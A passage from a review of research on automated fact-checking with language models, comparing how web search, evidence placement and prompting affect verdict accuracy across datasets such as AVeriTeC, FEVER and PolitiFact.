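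On AVeriTeC, the search probably failed more often with the full collections than with the small ones, though the figures exaggerate the difference. The judge received complete evidence for 99 claims with the small collections and for only six with the full ones, but "complete" is defined differently in each case. With the small collections, it means the judge received every answer the annotators had written, and such an answer can state the conclusion outright. With the full collections, it means the judge received at least one passage from every web page the annotators had cited. That passage might be irrelevant, and a page they didn't cite might contain the same fact as one they did.

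For 60 of the 99 claims with cited pages, the collection also lacked at least one of those pages. Missing pages can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because it was just as steep on the 39 claims with no pages missing, where correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13.

More searching didn't recover the loss. The question list changed the packet for about four claims in five, but it made about as many verdicts wrong as it corrected. The agent searched the most but delivered complete evidence for only 85 of the 128 Wikipedia claims, fewer than a single search did. Its 6-point lead on AVeriTeC could easily be due to chance. On 714 new claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the agent scored 54.2% and a single search scored 55.7%. The gate did slightly better, gaining between 1 and 4 points, when Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the experiment with less random variation.

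The study tested the system on 293 claims that its developers had already used while building it. With about 100 claims per dataset, the study would probably miss any gain smaller than 8 to 12 points. The larger models served only as judges, so the study can't show whether they would also search better.

### Where more searching has helped

In *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote queries for a second model with web access and read the second model's summaries until it was ready to judge the claim. On recent PolitiFact statements, this raised GPT-4's macro F1 from 59% to 72%. An older version of GPT-4 gained about 20 points, but that test used only 100 claims and its results varied widely between runs. PolitiFact's own articles were the most frequent source, but they don't explain the whole gain. In a version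 that searched with DuckDuckGo, GPT-4 scored 70% with PolitiFact available and 67% with the site blocked.

On FEVER 2.0, the same method left GPT-4's score at 85% and lowered GPT-3.5's by 5 points. Tian and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned this material. The choice of search collection also affected scores. GPT-3.5 scored about 50% on the PolitiFact statements when it searched Wikipedia, compared with 59% without search.

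They compared several searches with none, so their results don't contradict those of Pavlíček and colleagues, who tested whether further searches add anything to the first. DeVerna and colleagues also found that web search can greatly help GPT-4o with PolitiFact claims.

FIRE, often cited in favour of searching in steps, helps mainly by avoiding searches. At each step, a model either gives a verdict or, if it isn't confident, writes another query. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) found it about as accurate as the best rival system. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the cost of model calls by a factor of 7.6 on average, and search costs by a factor of 16.5. Requiring at least two searches per claim nearly doubled search costs and slightly lowered accuracy. On two of three test sets, GPT-4o did as well without search. On the third, its F1 for false claims rose from 0.57 without search to 0.68 with it.

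Xie and colleagues also sorted 135 of the system's errors by cause:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Unclear claims or wrong labels in the test sets | 44 |
| Missing or inaccurate evidence | 30 |
| Faulty or overly strict reasoning | 26 |
| Wrong facts in the model's memory | 16 |
| Questions on which opinions differ | 15 |
| Specialist knowledge needed | 4 |

Apart from problems with the test sets, problems with evidence caused the most errors, but they accounted for less than a quarter of the total. Other errors came from overly strict reasoning, such as rejecting a claim about a game called "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the name appeared in the evidence as "Word-Cross Puzzle".

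### A stronger model

In August 2026, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues concluded in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* that retrieval is the main bottleneck, the opposite of what Pavlíček and colleagues' small collections suggest. They based this partly on a test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC and 55 from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

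| Evidence given to the model | AVeriTeC | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 69% |
| One search | 38% | 60% |
| Search in steps, as in FIRE | 48% | 56% |
| The annotators' evidence | 87% | 71% |

On AVeriTeC, replacing the retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 49 points. Since the model and the prompt stayed the same, Usmanova and colleagues attribute the whole difference to retrieval.

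The first row makes that hard to accept, because a model that ignored the retrieved passages would have scored 81%. The poor result therefore came from both the search results and the model's response to them. If the model treated its task as judging the claim by the passages alone, it was even correct to abstain when the evidence was poor. The search also used a simple method that counts shared words, and AVeriTeC's reference evidence again consisted of the annotators' written answers, which no web search returns.

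Searching in steps succeeded on six more of the 63 AVeriTeC claims than a single search did, but on two fewer of the 55 ClimateCheck claims. The gain on AVeriTeC may come from extra passages rather than better queries, because the second search returned up to eight passages and the single search only three.

Training may teach a model to search more effectively than prompting does. OpenFC, which Wang and colleagues allowed up to 30 searches and page visits per claim, beat the other methods on average. It learned to search and to give verdicts in the same training, so its lead could come from either skill. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) trains a model to write questions, search and judge, while *ToE* (2026) trains an agent to choose where to look next, including for counter-evidence, and when to stop.

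### Evidence in the wrong place

A judge may also overlook a passage because of where it appears in the prompt. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the annotators' evidence for claims from three datasets. The researchers tested the evidence at eleven positions in prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens and filled the rest of each prompt with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas.

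The models generally did best with the evidence at the beginning or end. On claims from FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62% without evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. With the evidence in the middle of the llama text, it scored between 52% and 63%, depending on the length, which at worst was lower than its score without evidence. Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, scored at least 76% with the evidence in the middle.

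A judge can easily recognise text about llamas as irrelevant, but a real packet contains passages on the claim's subject, which may be more distracting. Real packets can also be shorter; Pavlíček and colleagues capped theirs at 16,000 characters, or roughly 4,000 tokens. A system can reduce the problem with little effort by putting its best passages first or last.

The five models also had difficulty with HOVER's multi-fact claims. Bernardelle and colleagues removed the search problem by giving the models all the evidence and nothing else, but they still got more than a third of the verdicts wrong, scoring only 61% to 65%.

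### Right verdicts for other reasons

Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, removed it differently, by giving newer models 84 of the false health claims that Glockner and colleagues had collected, each with the real study it misrepresents. The table shows how often the models rejected the claims.

| Model | From memory | Full study, short prompt | Full study, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
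| GPT-5 | 85% | 33% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 40% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 20% | 45% |

Reading the study made the models more likely to miss the error, as it did for the older models that Glockner and colleagues tested. Detailed fact-checking instructions restored much of the lost accuracy, which suggests the models could use the evidence but didn't do so unprompted. But every claim tested was false, so the instructions may only have made the models more likely to reject any claim. The models may also have scored higher by recalling published reviews of these claims from their training data.

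Ghafoor and colleagues then compared the models' reasoning with those expert reviews, using only explanations that had led to the right verdict. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate arguments, each of which started with the study's design and findings and ended with a named fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. A model's argument counted as matching an expert's if both ended with the same fallacy and contained similar points at each step.

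Only 10% to 19% of the models' arguments matched the experts' arguments. Most of the others still met the study's criteria, which required an argument to be faithful to the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. In total, 80% to 87% were acceptable. A model can therefore find a real flaw that the experts didn't mention, and it would lose marks for this on a test that accepts only the experts' reasoning.

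Those percentages may be too high, because the three models being tested also rated the arguments for relevance and sufficiency, and a researcher who knew which model had written each argument made the final decision on whether it was faithful to the study. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest share of acceptable arguments but rejected the fewest false claims, so we can infer little about the many claims it misjudged from its sound reasoning on those it got right.

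### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which verdicts a system can give. FIRE had to answer true or false, as did Tian and colleagues' agent, and Xie and colleagues left out claims that the evidence couldn't settle. Such tests can't detect wrongful abstention, which was the most common error when Pavlíček and colleagues used small collections. They also can't detect the overconfidence that lowered that system's score so much when the collection was all of Wikipedia.

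How much a search helps also depends on what the model learned in training. If the model can judge a claim without searching, as GPT-4 mostly could on FEVER 2.0, a search adds little and may make the verdict less accurate. Searching can help more with recent political claims, and when the collection contains the evidence. Some cited pages were missing from AVeriTeC's archive, so no sequence of queries could have found them.

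Replacing retrieved passages with the annotators' evidence also changes two things at once. The judge gets the deciding facts, and it no longer has to pick them out from related text. Usmanova and colleagues treat the whole improvement as evidence of search failure, although some of it may come from making the evidence easier to read. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would add the annotators' evidence to the passages a real search had returned, so that the judge still had to pick out the deciding facts.
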